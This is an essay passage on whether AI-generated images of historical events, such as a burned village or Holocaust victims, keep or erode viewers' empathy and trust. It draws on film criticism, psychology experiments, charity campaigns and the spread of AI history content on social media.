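Viewers who know from the narrator's introduction that the village really burned and that the flames on screen are generated may still feel nothing for the people who lived there. The scene could dull their concern for the villagers or make the night seem like something out of a film. But viewers who have just watched thatch catch fire may also listen to the teacher's letter more closely than those who only hear it read aloud. Critics and filmmakers argued about this long before image generators existed, mostly over films about the Holocaust.

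### The pictures Lanzmann refused to make

Claude Lanzmann's documentary *Shoah* (1985) runs for more than nine hours without any archive footage. Lanzmann interviewed survivors, bystanders and former SS men on camera, and filmed the sites of the camps as they looked decades later. In 1994 he attacked Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List* in *Le Monde*. He thought that a staged version of the killing lets audiences cry, feel relieved and believe that they have understood. He wrote that if he had found a film secretly shot by an SS man, showing people dying in a gas chamber, he would have destroyed it.

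He would have objected even to an accurate set, because it would have let the audience watch from a position that no surviving witness ever had and spared them the effort of imagining.

Lanzmann did stage some scenes. He rented a barber's shop in Israel for Abraham Bomba, whom the SS had forced to cut women's hair at Treblinka just before murdering them, and had him cut a man's hair while answering questions. He also hired a locomotive for a Polish railwayman who had driven trains to the camp. In both scenes a witness repeats his own movements, and nobody plays the dead. In 2015 he praised László Nemes's feature film *Son of Saul*, which follows a prisoner who has to work at the gas chambers and keeps most of the killing blurred or out of frame. So he seems to have refused to show the killing itself. His rule would exclude generated images of the villagers dying in their houses, but it would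 allow showing the river as it looks today while the letter is read. But he regarded the Holocaust as unlike any other event, so he might not have applied the rule to a village fire.

In *Reflections of Nazism* (1984), the historian Saul Friedländer, whose parents died in the Holocaust, asked why so many recent films and novels about Hitler and the SS were so seductive. He attributed their appeal to a mixture of death and kitsch, meaning art that offers easy, harmonious feelings, such as a hero's farewell by candlelight. The Nazis had used that mixture in their own ceremonies. Friedländer thought that later works could revive its appeal even when their makers meant to condemn Nazism, because audiences stopped thinking about the pain and began to enjoy the pictures.

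A generated village fire can easily be beautiful in this way, with sparks rising into a violet sky. Given how far generators sanitised the war in Ukraine, a filmmaker who accepts the first good-looking result will probably get an image with no injured people. The filmmaker can ask for an uglier picture, but a company's filter may block it.

Susan Sontag argued in *On Photography* (1977) that repeatedly seeing photographs of suffering deadens people's response, but in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003) she asked what evidence there was for this. She now thought that compassion is unstable and withers when people cannot act on it, so viewers may switch off because they feel helpless or afraid, however many pictures they have seen. This is a problem for historical images, since nobody can now help people who lost their homes in a 1905 raid. Viewers can still do something smaller, such as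 objecting when someone denies that the raid happened, but only those who think of it as real would bother.

Sontag did not object to invention itself. She wrote that Goya's etchings of the war in Spain claim only that "things like this happened", whereas a photograph claims to show exactly what was in front of the lens. A filmmaker who labels an image of a fire as generated is making the same claim as Goya, but with an image that looks like a photograph. Near the end of her 2003 book, she praises Jeff Wall's huge staged picture of Soviet soldiers killed in Afghanistan, which also looks like a photograph but can't be mistaken for a record because the dead soldiers are talking to each other.

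### Memories of things that happened to others

The best-known argument that media can bring people closer to the past is Alison Landsberg's *Prosthetic Memory* (2004). Landsberg, a cultural historian, observes that many people now learn about the past from films, television and museums rather than from their own families. These media engage the senses as well as the intellect, so people can come away with something more like a memory than a piece of information. She compares it to an artificial limb, which the wearer can feel and use although it is not natural to them. She argues that because nobody inherits such memories, they can make people care about a past that belongs to someone else's ancestors. By empathy she means feeling for people while recognising that their lives were different from one's own, not imagining oneself as the victim.

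The American television series *Holocaust*, which follows an invented Jewish family, is a good example of what she means. The survivor Elie Wiesel condemned it in *The New York Times* as cheap and untrue. When West German television showed it in January 1979, around 20 million people watched at least part of it, and thousands phoned the broadcasters. That July the West German parliament abolished the time limit on prosecuting murder, which allowed trials of Nazi killers to continue. Politicians had been debating the time limit for years, so the series was not the only cause. But it is hard to argue that a melodrama with actors detached West Germans from the Holocaust.

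Those viewers knew they were watching actors, but generated scenes still lack that cue. Landsberg's theory depends on viewers distinguishing their own past from other people's and from an invented one, and the vividness she values can make that harder.

Lanzmann, Friedländer, Sontag and Landsberg all reasoned from particular works and their own responses to them. Psychologists have begun to run experiments on how audiences react when they know or suspect that AI made a picture.

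### A painter called Jamie Kendricks

Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon of Columbia Business School ran five preregistered experiments with 1,598 people (Petrova, 2026, *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*). In the first, visitors to two large art museums looked at AI-generated paintings of miners, garment workers and survivors of natural disasters. The researchers told half of the visitors that a human artist had made the paintings. Those visitors reported more empathy for the people pictured than visitors who were told that AI had made the paintings.

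The second experiment used paintings by human artists, and again people who believed that AI had made them felt less empathy. In the third, people read poems about subjects such as love and family, and felt less awe when they thought a computer had written them. Awe is the response to something that seems vast and forces people to revise how they see things. In White and Ponce de Leon's statistical analysis, the loss of awe accounted for the loss of empathy.

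In the fourth experiment, passers-by in an office building lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then donate part of their participation payment to charity. Those who believed the painting was AI-generated were less likely to donate. In the last experiment, people who thought AI had made a painting of tsunami survivors found it less vast and felt less need to rethink anything.

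In every experiment both groups saw the same work and the researchers changed only what they said about it, so the effect came from belief about the maker. The results therefore do not show that generated pictures arouse less empathy than human ones. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare generated and human pictures under the same label. The museum visitors who believed Jamie Kendricks had made the generated pictures responded with more empathy than the other visitors did, but their added empathy depended on a false belief.

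White's explanation is that people stop looking for a message in a work when they hear that AI made it. "They're not searching for that deeper meaning," he says in Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*. This fits an earlier paper by Millet, Buehler and colleagues, *Defending humankind*, which found in four experiments with 1,708 people that they liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, because they thought it less creative and felt less awe. According to Petrova, the effect was larger among people who believe strongly that only humans can be creative. If that belief weakens as people grow up with image generators, the effect may shrink too.

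The evidence that the label lowers empathy is stronger than the evidence that it does so by reducing awe. White and Ponce de Leon varied the label but only measured awe, so the label could lower both awe and empathy through something else, such as annoyance at the use of AI.

An honest label may therefore reduce empathy for the filmmaker's story as well as trust in it. It is uncertain how far the result applies to a documentary. Visitors to an art museum expect a painting to express what its painter thought or felt. Viewers of the village film have less reason to wonder about the mind of whoever made the flames, because they are listening to the teacher, who was there. A caption that traces the scene to her letter would remind them of that. But White and Ponce de Leon did not test pictures that illustrate somebody's testimony, and Petrova lists works labelled as human-AI collaborations among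 the cases still to be studied.

The filmmaker can also leave the screen almost empty while the narrator reads. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a study of whether charts can make people care about humanitarian problems, found some evidence that stories and photographs of individuals in need remain the most effective way to get people to donate. There is no photograph for the village, but there is a story about an individual, told by the woman who was eight that night.

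### What happens to the cause

Charities have long used pictures of suffering to make strangers care, and they can measure the response in donations. In 2026 the University of East Anglia published *Artificial Authenticity*, a report on 171 generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% of the images were meant to look like photographs, and about a third depicted poverty, often showing children.

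The researchers also sorted more than 400 public comments on these campaigns. In 141 of them people discussed the ethics of AI or whether the pictures were authentic, and in 122 they criticised the technical quality. Only 80 dealt with the humanitarian issue, even though the charities had captioned 85% of the images as AI-generated. Where a charity had not disclosed the use of AI, commenters investigated and argued over whether the picture was fake. Commenters also complained that WWF Denmark was wasting energy by generating images to promote sustainability.

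If viewers of the village film reacted like this, they would talk about the horses' legs and forget the fire, which would be a form of detachment even if nobody was deceived. But the comments are weak evidence that most viewers do this. The figures include no comparison with ordinary charity photographs, which may also draw off-topic comments. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) reports that the comments came from public social media threads where people had shared the images. People who comment on charity campaigns or generated history videos are a small part of the audience, and they may differ a lot from those who look at a picture, feel something and move on. Someone can also complain about a charity's picture and still donate.

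In *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023) found across three experiments that charity advertisements worked less well with AI-generated pictures, partly because people felt less empathy and so expected to feel less guilty if they did not give. Charities could do better by making an ethical motive for using AI obvious. In extraordinary circumstances, people accepted generated pictures, which were then likely to do about as well as real ones. This agrees with Li and Lu's finding that an organisation's reason for using AI affects how much people trust it. A lack of photographs seems as good a reason as most for generating images of a historical event, but the experiments concerned living people who needed help, so they don't show whether viewers would accept it.

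During Ramadan in 2023, the British food charity Charity Right ran advertisements on Meta's platforms, some with a photograph its team had taken of a girl in Sudan and others with an AI-generated version of the same scene. The text, targeting and budget were the same. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, a case study for fundraisers, reports that the two kinds of advertisement raised almost identical sums.

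Charity Right did not tell the public that some pictures were generated until the campaign had ended, so most donors presumably took them for photographs. The test therefore does not contradict White and Ponce de Leon, whose participants gave less when they believed that AI had made the painting. The case study also contains no figures, and Abbas writes that the platform showed the generated pictures considerably more often. If they raised the same amount in total, they raised less per showing. The charity now uses generated images for quick tests and for attracting new people, and keeps real photographs for building long-term trust.

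Afterwards some people on Reddit welcomed the savings, while others called the pictures dishonest. Charity Right also raised the question of how to protect the dignity and identity of the children it photographs, a concern that historians of recent atrocities will recognise. A generated picture can spare a survivor from posing. But many donors still want "authentic" imagery even when privacy is at stake, according to *Artificial authenticity*, an article about the East Anglia research from Bond, a British network of development organisations.

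### Stronger feelings, less help

Climate campaigners have also used generated pictures. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 people. Highly realistic generated pictures of disasters strengthened people's emotions, but they also reduced trust in the source and provoked reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense that someone is pushing them. The pictures did not increase support for climate action.

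The harm was greatest when the pictures were very realistic and people either suspected that AI had made them or saw a label saying so. People who suspected AI when the source had not disclosed it also became less willing to make personal sacrifices for the climate. Sontag's doubt about compassion applies here, since these viewers were less willing to act even though they felt more.

A disaster picture in a climate campaign usually represents a type of event, and the campaigners want something from the viewer beyond attention and belief. The maker of the village film wants only those two things, so viewers may resist it less. But viewers who suspect that the film puts the riders in uniform to blame the state have the same reason to resist as people who distrust climate campaigners.

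### Two films about Antarctica

The experiment closest to a history documentary is in *No Anchor, No Trust*, a filmmaker's doctoral thesis (Bötel-Azzinnaro, 2025). She made two short films about life at Antarctic research stations and the unexplained death of Rodney Marks, an Australian astrophysicist, at the South Pole in 2000. Three people who had worked in Antarctica tell the story, with the same words in both versions. The real film uses photographs, camera footage and music by human musicians. The synthetic film replaces many of the location shots with generated ones, most of which started from real photographs, and uses AI-generated music and sound effects.

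Marks appears only in still photographs in the real film, but he moves in two brief shots in the synthetic film, blinking in one and turning his head in the other. Bötel-Azzinnaro did not contact Marks's family, because only participants in the study could see the film.

Each participant watched one film and answered the same questions. Everyone received an information sheet saying that the film might contain AI-generated material, but it did not identify which version did.

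| | Real film (41 people) | Synthetic film (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the film's accuracy | 17% | 64.7% |
| Doubted its credibility because of the visuals or editing | 20% | 47.1% |
| Average authenticity, out of 10 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Average immersion, out of 10 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Average empathy, out of 10, among those who rated it | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Would accept AI recreations of places | 70% | 57.6% |
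| Would accept AI recreations of dead people | 45% | 34.4% |

Viewers of the synthetic film reported much less trust in it but more empathy than viewers of the real film. None of them rated their empathy 1 or 2, while nine viewers of the real film did. Bötel-Azzinnaro calls this the empathy–ethics paradox and suggests that the moving images of Marks brought viewers closer to him but also made them uneasy.

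The loss of trust is probably real, since chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of nearly 48 percentage points, even in groups this small. Viewers of the generated film pointed to a cartoonish penguin, an Australian flag with misplaced stars and lettering that changed on screen. The penguin was the only clip that Bötel-Azzinnaro had generated from text alone. When viewers of the real film noticed a blurred sea or a frozen frame, they mostly blamed poor filming. She concludes that people excuse flaws in footage they believe to be real and treat flaws in generated footage as proof of fakery. That is plausible, but the flaws also differed in kind, because a blurred sea is normal in a film shot from a boat, while a camera would not make lettering change.

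Bötel-Azzinnaro describes the assignment as random, but she recruited the two groups differently. A paid panel supplied many of the people who saw the real film. The panel company then refused to distribute the synthetic film because of its length, so she recruited most of that film's viewers through her own LinkedIn contacts. People connected to a researcher who makes films with AI are probably better than average at spotting it and more inclined to worry about it, which could account for part of the gap in trust.

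The empathy result is much less certain. Participants could skip any emotion they did not want to rate, and only 27 of the 34 viewers of the synthetic film rated empathy, compared with 36 of the 41 who saw the real one. Some of those who skipped it may have felt none. Counting each skipped rating as a 1 gives averages of 4.5 for the real film and 5.4 for the synthetic one, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Nine people in each group rated empathy 8 or higher, so the difference lies mainly among people who felt little or moderate empathy. Elsewhere in the thesis, Bötel-Azzinnaro gives the real film an average of about 7.4 for empathy, which would reverse the result, but the distribution of scores she describes fits an average of 5.0.

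The survey also did not ask whom viewers felt empathy for. It may have been Marks, his colleagues or anyone who spends a winter at the South Pole. Bötel-Azzinnaro acknowledges that viewers did not say they felt closer to Marks, so the idea that the blink moved them is a guess. The numbers support only the more modest claim that doubt about the pictures did not visibly destroy empathy.

One viewer of the synthetic film described detachment, writing that the very brief mention of Marks's death "made the man's death feel not very real". The viewer objected to how little the film said about the death, and both versions used the same words. A filmmaker could conclude that a death needs some time on screen, whatever the pictures look like.

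### Places and the dead

The clearest result in the thesis is that more people in both groups approved of using AI to recreate places than to recreate the dead, by about 25 percentage points in one group and 23 in the other. The differences in recruitment matter less here, because each person answered both questions. One participant wrote that "Dead people should be left to rest", and others objected that the dead cannot consent. People who supported recreating places usually did so on the condition that the film tells viewers about it.

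Those who accepted recreations of the dead compared them to an actor in a reconstruction, or wanted the family's permission. One would allow them for stories from before film footage existed, which would include the village's. But it matters who is shown. Marks's family and colleagues remember his face, and a generated blink adds a movement he never made. An invented neighbour carrying bedding uses no real person's likeness. The teacher falls between these cases, since she was a real person with a brother and perhaps living relatives, but the filmmaker does not know what she looked like.

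The street and the river are the safest things to generate by this measure. Lanzmann would also find an empty street with smoke over it more acceptable than a crowd. But the empty street would give viewers less to feel for, and the people are why the story matters.

### Whether empathy goes when trust goes

In White and Ponce de Leon's experiments, learning that AI had made a picture lowered empathy. In Bünzli and Eppler's, trust fell while emotions grew stronger, and in Bötel-Azzinnaro's, trust fell but empathy held up. These results are compatible because the studies changed different things. White and Ponce de Leon kept the picture the same and changed only what viewers believed about it, which isolated the loss of empathy caused by suspicion. The climate and Antarctica studies also changed the pictures, and a vivid scene can add more feeling than suspicion removes. The synthetic Antarctic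 film also featured the same three speakers as the real one, so viewers could doubt the penguin and still feel sorry for Marks.

A film can therefore keep viewers' empathy while losing their trust, or the reverse. This is only partly reassuring, because viewers may pity the villagers as they would characters in a novel, and researchers could not tell this from empathy scores. They would need to ask viewers whether they think the villagers existed, and ask again some weeks later, when the film's emotional effect has faded.

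Photographic realism seems to be the main source of trouble. Highly realistic disaster pictures reduced trust in campaigners the most, and Bond reports that charity images made to look like photographs drew the most backlash, while audiences tended to receive illustrations and clearly stylised pictures better. Silhouettes or drawings of the riders would therefore give viewers less to pick out as fake. These experiments cannot show whether viewers would then care more about the girl by the river than if they had only heard her account, because none compared a picture with the witness's words alone.

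## What happened when generated history spread on social media?

The only record of the girl by the river is a few dictated sentences, so a filmmaker who gives her a face is at least filling a gap. Many people who post generated history online lack that justification. In May 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum on the site of the camp, objected to a Facebook page, "90's History", that was publishing invented portraits of murdered people whose real photographs the memorial had already put online.

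### New faces for real victims

The memorial regularly posts victims' photographs with their names, dates and short biographies. According to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, the page reworded these facts and put its own pictures beside them. The memorial's photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942, is grainy, but the page showed a polished, stylised portrait. The page also invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child whom the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz.

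The memorial wrote, "These are not real photos of the victims," and called the images "digital inventions". It reported the page to Meta, which replied that the content did not violate its policies.

In Waterman-de Jong's case, the page replaced a trace of a real woman with an invented face under her name. The true facts in the caption probably made the deception more effective, since the memorial would have confirmed the name and dates for any reader who checked.

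Other pages get the facts wrong as well. For *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers (2026) showed Peter Kraus, a survivor and retired obstetrician in Queensland, a post about himself. The boy in the picture did not look like him and lacked the glasses he wore at eight. According to the text, he was taken to Auschwitz, but his train had turned away after bombs destroyed a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. He was at least able to correct the post himself. Olga Horak, another survivor, died in 2024, so her grandson had to say that the young woman pictured in a post about her was not his grandmother. Many of the people murdered in the camps have no living relative who remembers their faces and could make such a correction.

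### Sixty-seven cents a post

In August 2025 a BBC investigation traced many of the Holocaust images to a network of content creators in Pakistan, and found similar accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria. They were posting AI slop, mass-produced generated content meant mainly to attract attention and advertising money. They were exploiting Meta's content monetisation programme, which is invitation-only and pays for views and popular posts. One account showed screenshots claiming $20,000 in earnings from several such schemes, but the BBC could not verify the claim.

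Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani man who lives on this kind of income, told the BBC that he did not make Holocaust images and had not known what the word meant, but he knew that history brings in viewers. He said a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to people in Britain, the United States and Europe, whose views he estimated were worth eight times as much as those from Asia.

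The BBC found history pages that posted more than 50 times a day. At 50 posts a day, an income of $1,000 a month comes to about 67 cents a post. That is too little to pay for an illustrator or an hour of archival research, but it is enough if the picture and the story cost almost nothing to make.

The subject hardly matters to such a business. Martin Degeling of the non-profit research group AI Forensics told AFP that spammers have to "constantly switch topics" to keep provoking emotion (Malay Mail, 2025). The BBC saw an instructional video in which a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to post about, and its answers included the Holocaust.

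Views from Western users are worth more, which would also explain why the pages target English speakers. In Possin's collection of 100 Facebook posts about concentration camps, 99 were aimed at English speakers. Prisoners spoke English in 16% of the videos and German in only 4%.

Most of those posts can't have earned much. The median post had 115 likes, none went viral, and the median account had about 8,400 followers, compared with 300,000 in Rahman's example. Possin concludes that the problem is the number of posts, not the reach of any one of them. He started from recent posts about Neuengamme, a camp near Hamburg, and may have missed the most popular ones, since the BBC found images with tens of thousands of likes. But if his sample is anywhere near typical, most people making these posts hope to be paid but earn little.

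A third of the posts showed prisoners helping one another, and 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators. Only 11% showed anyone dead or badly injured, which may partly reflect platform rules on violent images. Possin concludes that slop romanticises the Holocaust more than it downplays it. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation responsible for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, is more worried about images of well-fed prisoners. He told AFP that such images are meant to suggest the camps weren't so bad, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). Possin's sample is too selective to show how common such propaganda is.

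### The memorials' letter

On 13 January 2026 the Digital History and Memory network, which links German memorials and archives, published its open letter to the platforms. The letter describes invented scenes of the camps and their liberation, such as reunions between prisoners and liberators or crying children behind barbed wire. It says the makers of these scenes combine "fragments of historical facts and emotionalized fiction".

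The letter distinguishes content farms, which want clicks and advertising revenue, from people who want to dilute the facts, confuse victims with perpetrators or spread revisionist accounts. It adds that the platforms' algorithms favour emotional posts whether or not they are true.

The signatories object that the images trivialise the crimes, lead users to doubt genuine documents and undermine the institutions that look after those documents. They also want to protect survivors and their descendants from strangers who exploit their life stories for profit. The German text uses the word *Verkitschung*, turning something into kitsch, which fits Possin's findings better than the English version's "trivialising". The signatories say that they are not against digital remembrance and that AI can be useful in teaching history. They ask the platforms to do five things:

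1. Act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Exclude accounts that spread it from all payment programmes.
4. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it where the label is missing.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts to improve detection.

Gedenkstättenforum's *Konsequentes Vorgehen gegen KI-generierte Holocaust-Verfälschungen auf Social Media-Plattformen* (2026) lists another 39 institutions and projects that had signed by 27 March, including the Mauthausen memorial in Austria and Kazerne Dossin in Belgium.

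The labels demanded would not have solved the problem that started the dispute. An "AI-generated" label would stop the false portrait of Helena Waterman-de Jong from passing as a photograph, but the portrait would still show a murdered woman with somebody else's face. The demand to act against distortion covers her case but is much harder to apply to others. Prisoners did share bread, so a moderator would have to decide whether a generated picture of two men doing so distorts history or only sentimentalises it.

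The demand about payment avoids some of this difficulty, because a platform can stop paying an account without deleting anything. Content farms have little reason to post except money, but propagandists would continue without it.

### What governments and platforms did

Wolfram Weimer, Germany's state minister for culture and media, backed the memorials within days. Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters that he supported clear labels and, where necessary, removal, calling this "a matter of respect" for the millions of people the Nazis persecuted and killed. He also told AFP that nobody should make money from such images, and reminded the platforms of their obligations under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

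TikTok replied to the letter that it wanted to exclude the accounts in question from payment and introduce automated verification, according to Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials. None of the American companies had replied to the memorials by 27 January. But Meta told German television that it had deleted a number of accounts for inauthentic behaviour, that it excluded users who broke its rules from payment, and that generated content was technically difficult to spot, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*.

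Meta had already removed some pages in August 2025, after the BBC asked about them, but it said then that the fake images did not violate its content policies. The pages had broken rules on impersonation and on trading pages. One of them, 90's History, had earlier used the name of the Tennessee fire marshal's office. A page that invented victims' faces under its own name would apparently have broken no rule.

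In March 2026 Facebook updated its rules on rewarding "original" content. According to Tubefilter (2026), the company does not specifically class AI-generated material as spam or low quality. The rules might encourage pages to replace museum photographs, because a copied photograph is unoriginal and a generated portrait could count as new. The same month the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for better labelling of deceptive AI content in a case about a fabricated video of a current war (*Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*). Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes a broader move by Meta from removing false content to labelling it and letting users judge. This makes labels more important, but Meta had left most of Possin's camp posts without one.

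The payments did not become much more selective either. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, August 2026) reported on an investigation which found that Meta's programme was paying prominent neo-Nazi accounts. In November the Nexus Project, a research group on antisemitism, published a test of Instagram with newly created accounts. After less than an hour of watching antisemitic videos, the researchers saw almost nothing else in their feed, and they found that AI had generated much of the antisemitic material on the platform (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*). The group blames Meta's January 2025 cutback in moderation.

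In Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt says the platforms have little interest in regulating any content because the Trump administration readily treats intervention as an attack on free speech. This may well be right, but it doesn't explain why a company would have to pay the accounts.

### Waking up in 1351

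A different kind of generated history became popular on TikTok in early 2025. The videos have titles such as "POV: You wake up during the black plague", where POV stands for point of view. They show a few short scenes as if through someone else's eyes, with that person's hands or feet in view, along with captions and sound effects.

Brolich and Neovesky (2026), in *Examining AI-Generated Historical Narratives and Their Reception*, used TikTok's research interface to collect data on 5,565 English-language videos of this type from January to September 2025. The videos had about 765 million views in total, but the median video had only 876. One video had nearly 68 million views, about 9% of the total. Views were therefore concentrated in a small share of the videos.

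Disasters, wars and executions were common subjects. Some captions contained mistakes, such as those on 17 videos inviting viewers to wake up as a caveman in 40 BC. The researchers could not check the pictures, because the interface supplies captions, figures and comments but not the videos.

About 52% of the videos carried the hashtag #ai. Brolich and Neovesky take this, along with the many comments about AI, as a sign that the technology's novelty helped drive the trend. Barbara Keys, a historian at Durham University, found nothing informative in a video about the Chernobyl power plant and told the BBC that the interest must lie in what AI can do. Testing this idea would require comparing the reach of videos with and without the hashtag. Some of the other 48% may also have disclosed their use of AI, through TikTok's own label or text on screen.

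### The makers' defence

Dan, the British maker behind POV Lab, and Hogne, a Norwegian who runs Time Traveller POV, defended their work in the BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous'*. Dan calls his videos artistic interpretations meant to evoke the feeling of a period and "spark curiosity about the past". He says he labels all of them as AI-made and encourages viewers to do their own research. Hogne says he feels responsible for being accurate now that millions of people are watching, but that he is not a history expert and works alone.

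Dan and Hogne work more slowly than a content farm. Dan spends about four hours on a video and Hogne eight, much of it correcting the generator's output. A page that posts 50 times a day puts out about seventeen pictures in eight hours.

Historians consulted by the BBC still found many errors. In Hogne's plague video, which had 53 million views, Amy Boyington noticed large glazed windows and a railway track in a town of the 1300s. Dan's Pompeii video shows the eruption of Vesuvius beginning with lava spewing everywhere. Hannah Platts pointed out that it did not begin that way, and Pliny the Younger left an eyewitness account. The video also shows a modern bread roll, although carbonised loaves survive from the town. The reactor in the Chernobyl clip is based on pictures taken after the explosion, which Keys thinks makes Soviet technology look worse than it was.

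Unlike the riders' coats, these details are recorded in sources that Dan or Hogne could have looked up. Hogne asks ChatGPT what people and places looked like. When the BBC raised the lack of sources, he said he might add links in future.

Boyington still thinks such videos can be a "gateway into history" that inspires people to do their own research. She worries most about young people who first encounter a period this way, and Platts fears that students will repeat what they have seen as fact. In effect, the makers and their critics agree that viewers will learn something from the videos but disagree about whether they will check it.

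There is very little evidence on whether generated history videos lead viewers to better sources. Brolich and Neovesky analysed comments, which record viewers' reactions but not what they read afterwards, and the median video in their study had one comment. They also cite a survey in which 67.5% of people aged 18 to 39 in Germany called digital formats important to them for finding out about National Socialism. This shows that people look for history online, but not that generated videos lead them to better sources.

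The nearest thing to evidence of learning is the audience for a TikTok video criticising the trend. The history influencer Susanne Siegert posted it in February 2025 in response to generated clips titled "POV: You wake up in Auschwitz". *Mit Algorithmen gedenken* (Ebbrecht-Hartmann, 2026) reports that her video had nearly 326,000 views by November, while the most successful of the clips she criticised had 108,700. So there was an audience for a serious explanation, though nobody knows how many of those viewers had seen the clips first. A proper test would show some people a generated video and others an ordinary one about the same event, then record what they looked up over the following weeks.

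### Format, subject and money

Brolich and Neovesky compared 1,000 comments under Holocaust videos with 1,000 under Black Death videos that used the same first-person format on the same platform. They flagged 149 of the Holocaust comments as hate speech, disinformation or otherwise offensive, but only 18 of the Black Death ones. The format alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

One researcher labelled all 2,000 comments, and the other reviewed only a subsample. Many comments were short and ambiguous, so another annotator would surely have produced somewhat different numbers. But labelling mistakes could explain this gap only if the annotator had misjudged more than a hundred comments in the same direction.

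The sampling is a bigger problem, because 14,676 of the 16,390 Black Death comments apparently came from one very popular video. The comparison is therefore largely between that video's general audience and the smaller audiences of several Holocaust videos, which may have included more people looking for that subject. It seems safe to say that the Holocaust attracts hostile comments that the plague does not, but the eightfold difference is probably specific to these videos.

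This also complicates the makers' defence. Holocaust videos drew more explanatory comments, but some of those presented denial as fact, such as false claims about Red Cross statistics. A curious viewer who read the comments to learn more would have found denial among the explanations.

People also made exploitative videos about the Holocaust before image generators were available. In the summer of 2020, teenagers on TikTok painted wounds on their faces, wore yellow cardboard stars and acted out mostly invented stories of victims, sometimes as POV videos. Ebbrecht-Hartmann sees the AI-generated Auschwitz clips of 2025 as a further trend in the same format.

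Mass production, on the other hand, seems to be driven by money, whatever the subject. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found pages with names like "Britain Awakens" that posted fake images and bogus stories about British politics, and most of their managers appeared to be in Vietnam. More than 100 of these posts had over 380,000 reactions. On YouTube, hours-long generated videos about medieval cures or the American frontier compete with the work of historians who spend weeks on research, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube and Drowning Out Real History*.

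Format matters most for whether viewers mistake a generated picture for a historical record. The historian Sebastian Kubon's test is whether anyone could have filmed the scene. The plague videos fail it, and viewers can see that even if they miss the railway track. The Facebook pictures are set in the age of the camera, 61 of Possin's 100 posts were in black and white, and the stills mostly imitated historical photographs. In that respect the Facebook format is more dangerous than the TikTok one, though a filmmaker could easily copy either.

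Ending the payments would probably stop most of the false portraits, because few people would invent fifty victims a day without being paid. It would not have stopped the teenagers of 2020, and it would do little to stop people from writing jokes about gas chambers under a video of Auschwitz.

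## Can generated images show events that no camera recorded?

The Auschwitz Memorial could counter the false portraits with real ones, but few pictures exist of daily life in the camps on Nauru and on Manus Island, in Papua New Guinea, where Australia sent refugees. According to Whiteman's 2023 CNN report, *These images aren't real*, this is because the authorities restricted journalists' access and at first banned mobile phones.

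### Whose past has pictures

The camps are an extreme case, but people with money or authority have always mostly decided where cameras went. A landowner in 1905 could sit for a portrait, while his labourers appeared in the background if they appeared at all. Colonial officials photographed the people they governed, but for official purposes. Nobody who died before the 1820s left a photograph. For *Generative AI in Documentary Photography*, Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2025) interviewed six documentary photographers, one of whom wondered what generators could do where the only surviving archives are those "constructed by the colonizer". Colonized people could use generators to make the pictures missing from those archives.

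The best argument for generating images of events that no camera recorded is about power. If only traces such as photographs may accompany a true story, whoever controlled the cameras also decides which stories get pictures. A government that keeps photographers out of a camp benefits from the secrecy, and benefits again when scrupulous broadcasters leave the camp out for lack of images, as *The Good Fight* left out Stalinist terror. People who can neither draw nor pay an illustrator lose most. With a generator, a witness can describe a tent and correct the resulting image the same afternoon. Police artists already work this way, redrawing a suspect's face as the witness corrects them.

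Image generators learned from the same archives that have the gaps. Martinez and colleagues cite research in which people from marginalised communities found that generators distorted or omitted their local visual styles. Generators are therefore likely to do worst at depicting the people for whom the argument for using them is strongest, unless someone with better knowledge corrects the images.

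### Two elders and a vanished building

*Visual Reconstruction as Memory Negotiation* (Zhang, 2026) sets out a procedure for making such corrections, meant for places where elders' spoken accounts are the main source for recent social change and few pictures survive. Zhang argues that talk tends to leave the layout and materials of a place vague, and that conversation alone may not reveal differences between several people's memories of it. In Zhang's example, two elders remember a building that no longer exists.

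1. An interviewer guides the elders through a description of the scene, including where things stood, what they were made of and how the place felt.
2. A text-to-image generator produces a draft from the description. The elders and the interviewer treat it as something to criticise.
3. The elders point out what is wrong, what is missing and what matters most. The interviewer revises the picture over several rounds and keeps every version.
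4. The elders compare their drafts and discuss the differences. Neither has to give way.
5. The interviewer archives the pictures and all the earlier versions, with a short record of what the elders agreed on, doubted and disputed.

Suppose one elder remembers the door facing the street and the other remembers it facing the yard. An illustrator with one page to fill would have to pick one version. Zhang's archive would keep both images and note the disagreement, so a later historian would know that the door's position is uncertain. The saved versions would also serve as paradata, a published record of the sources and guesses behind a reconstruction.

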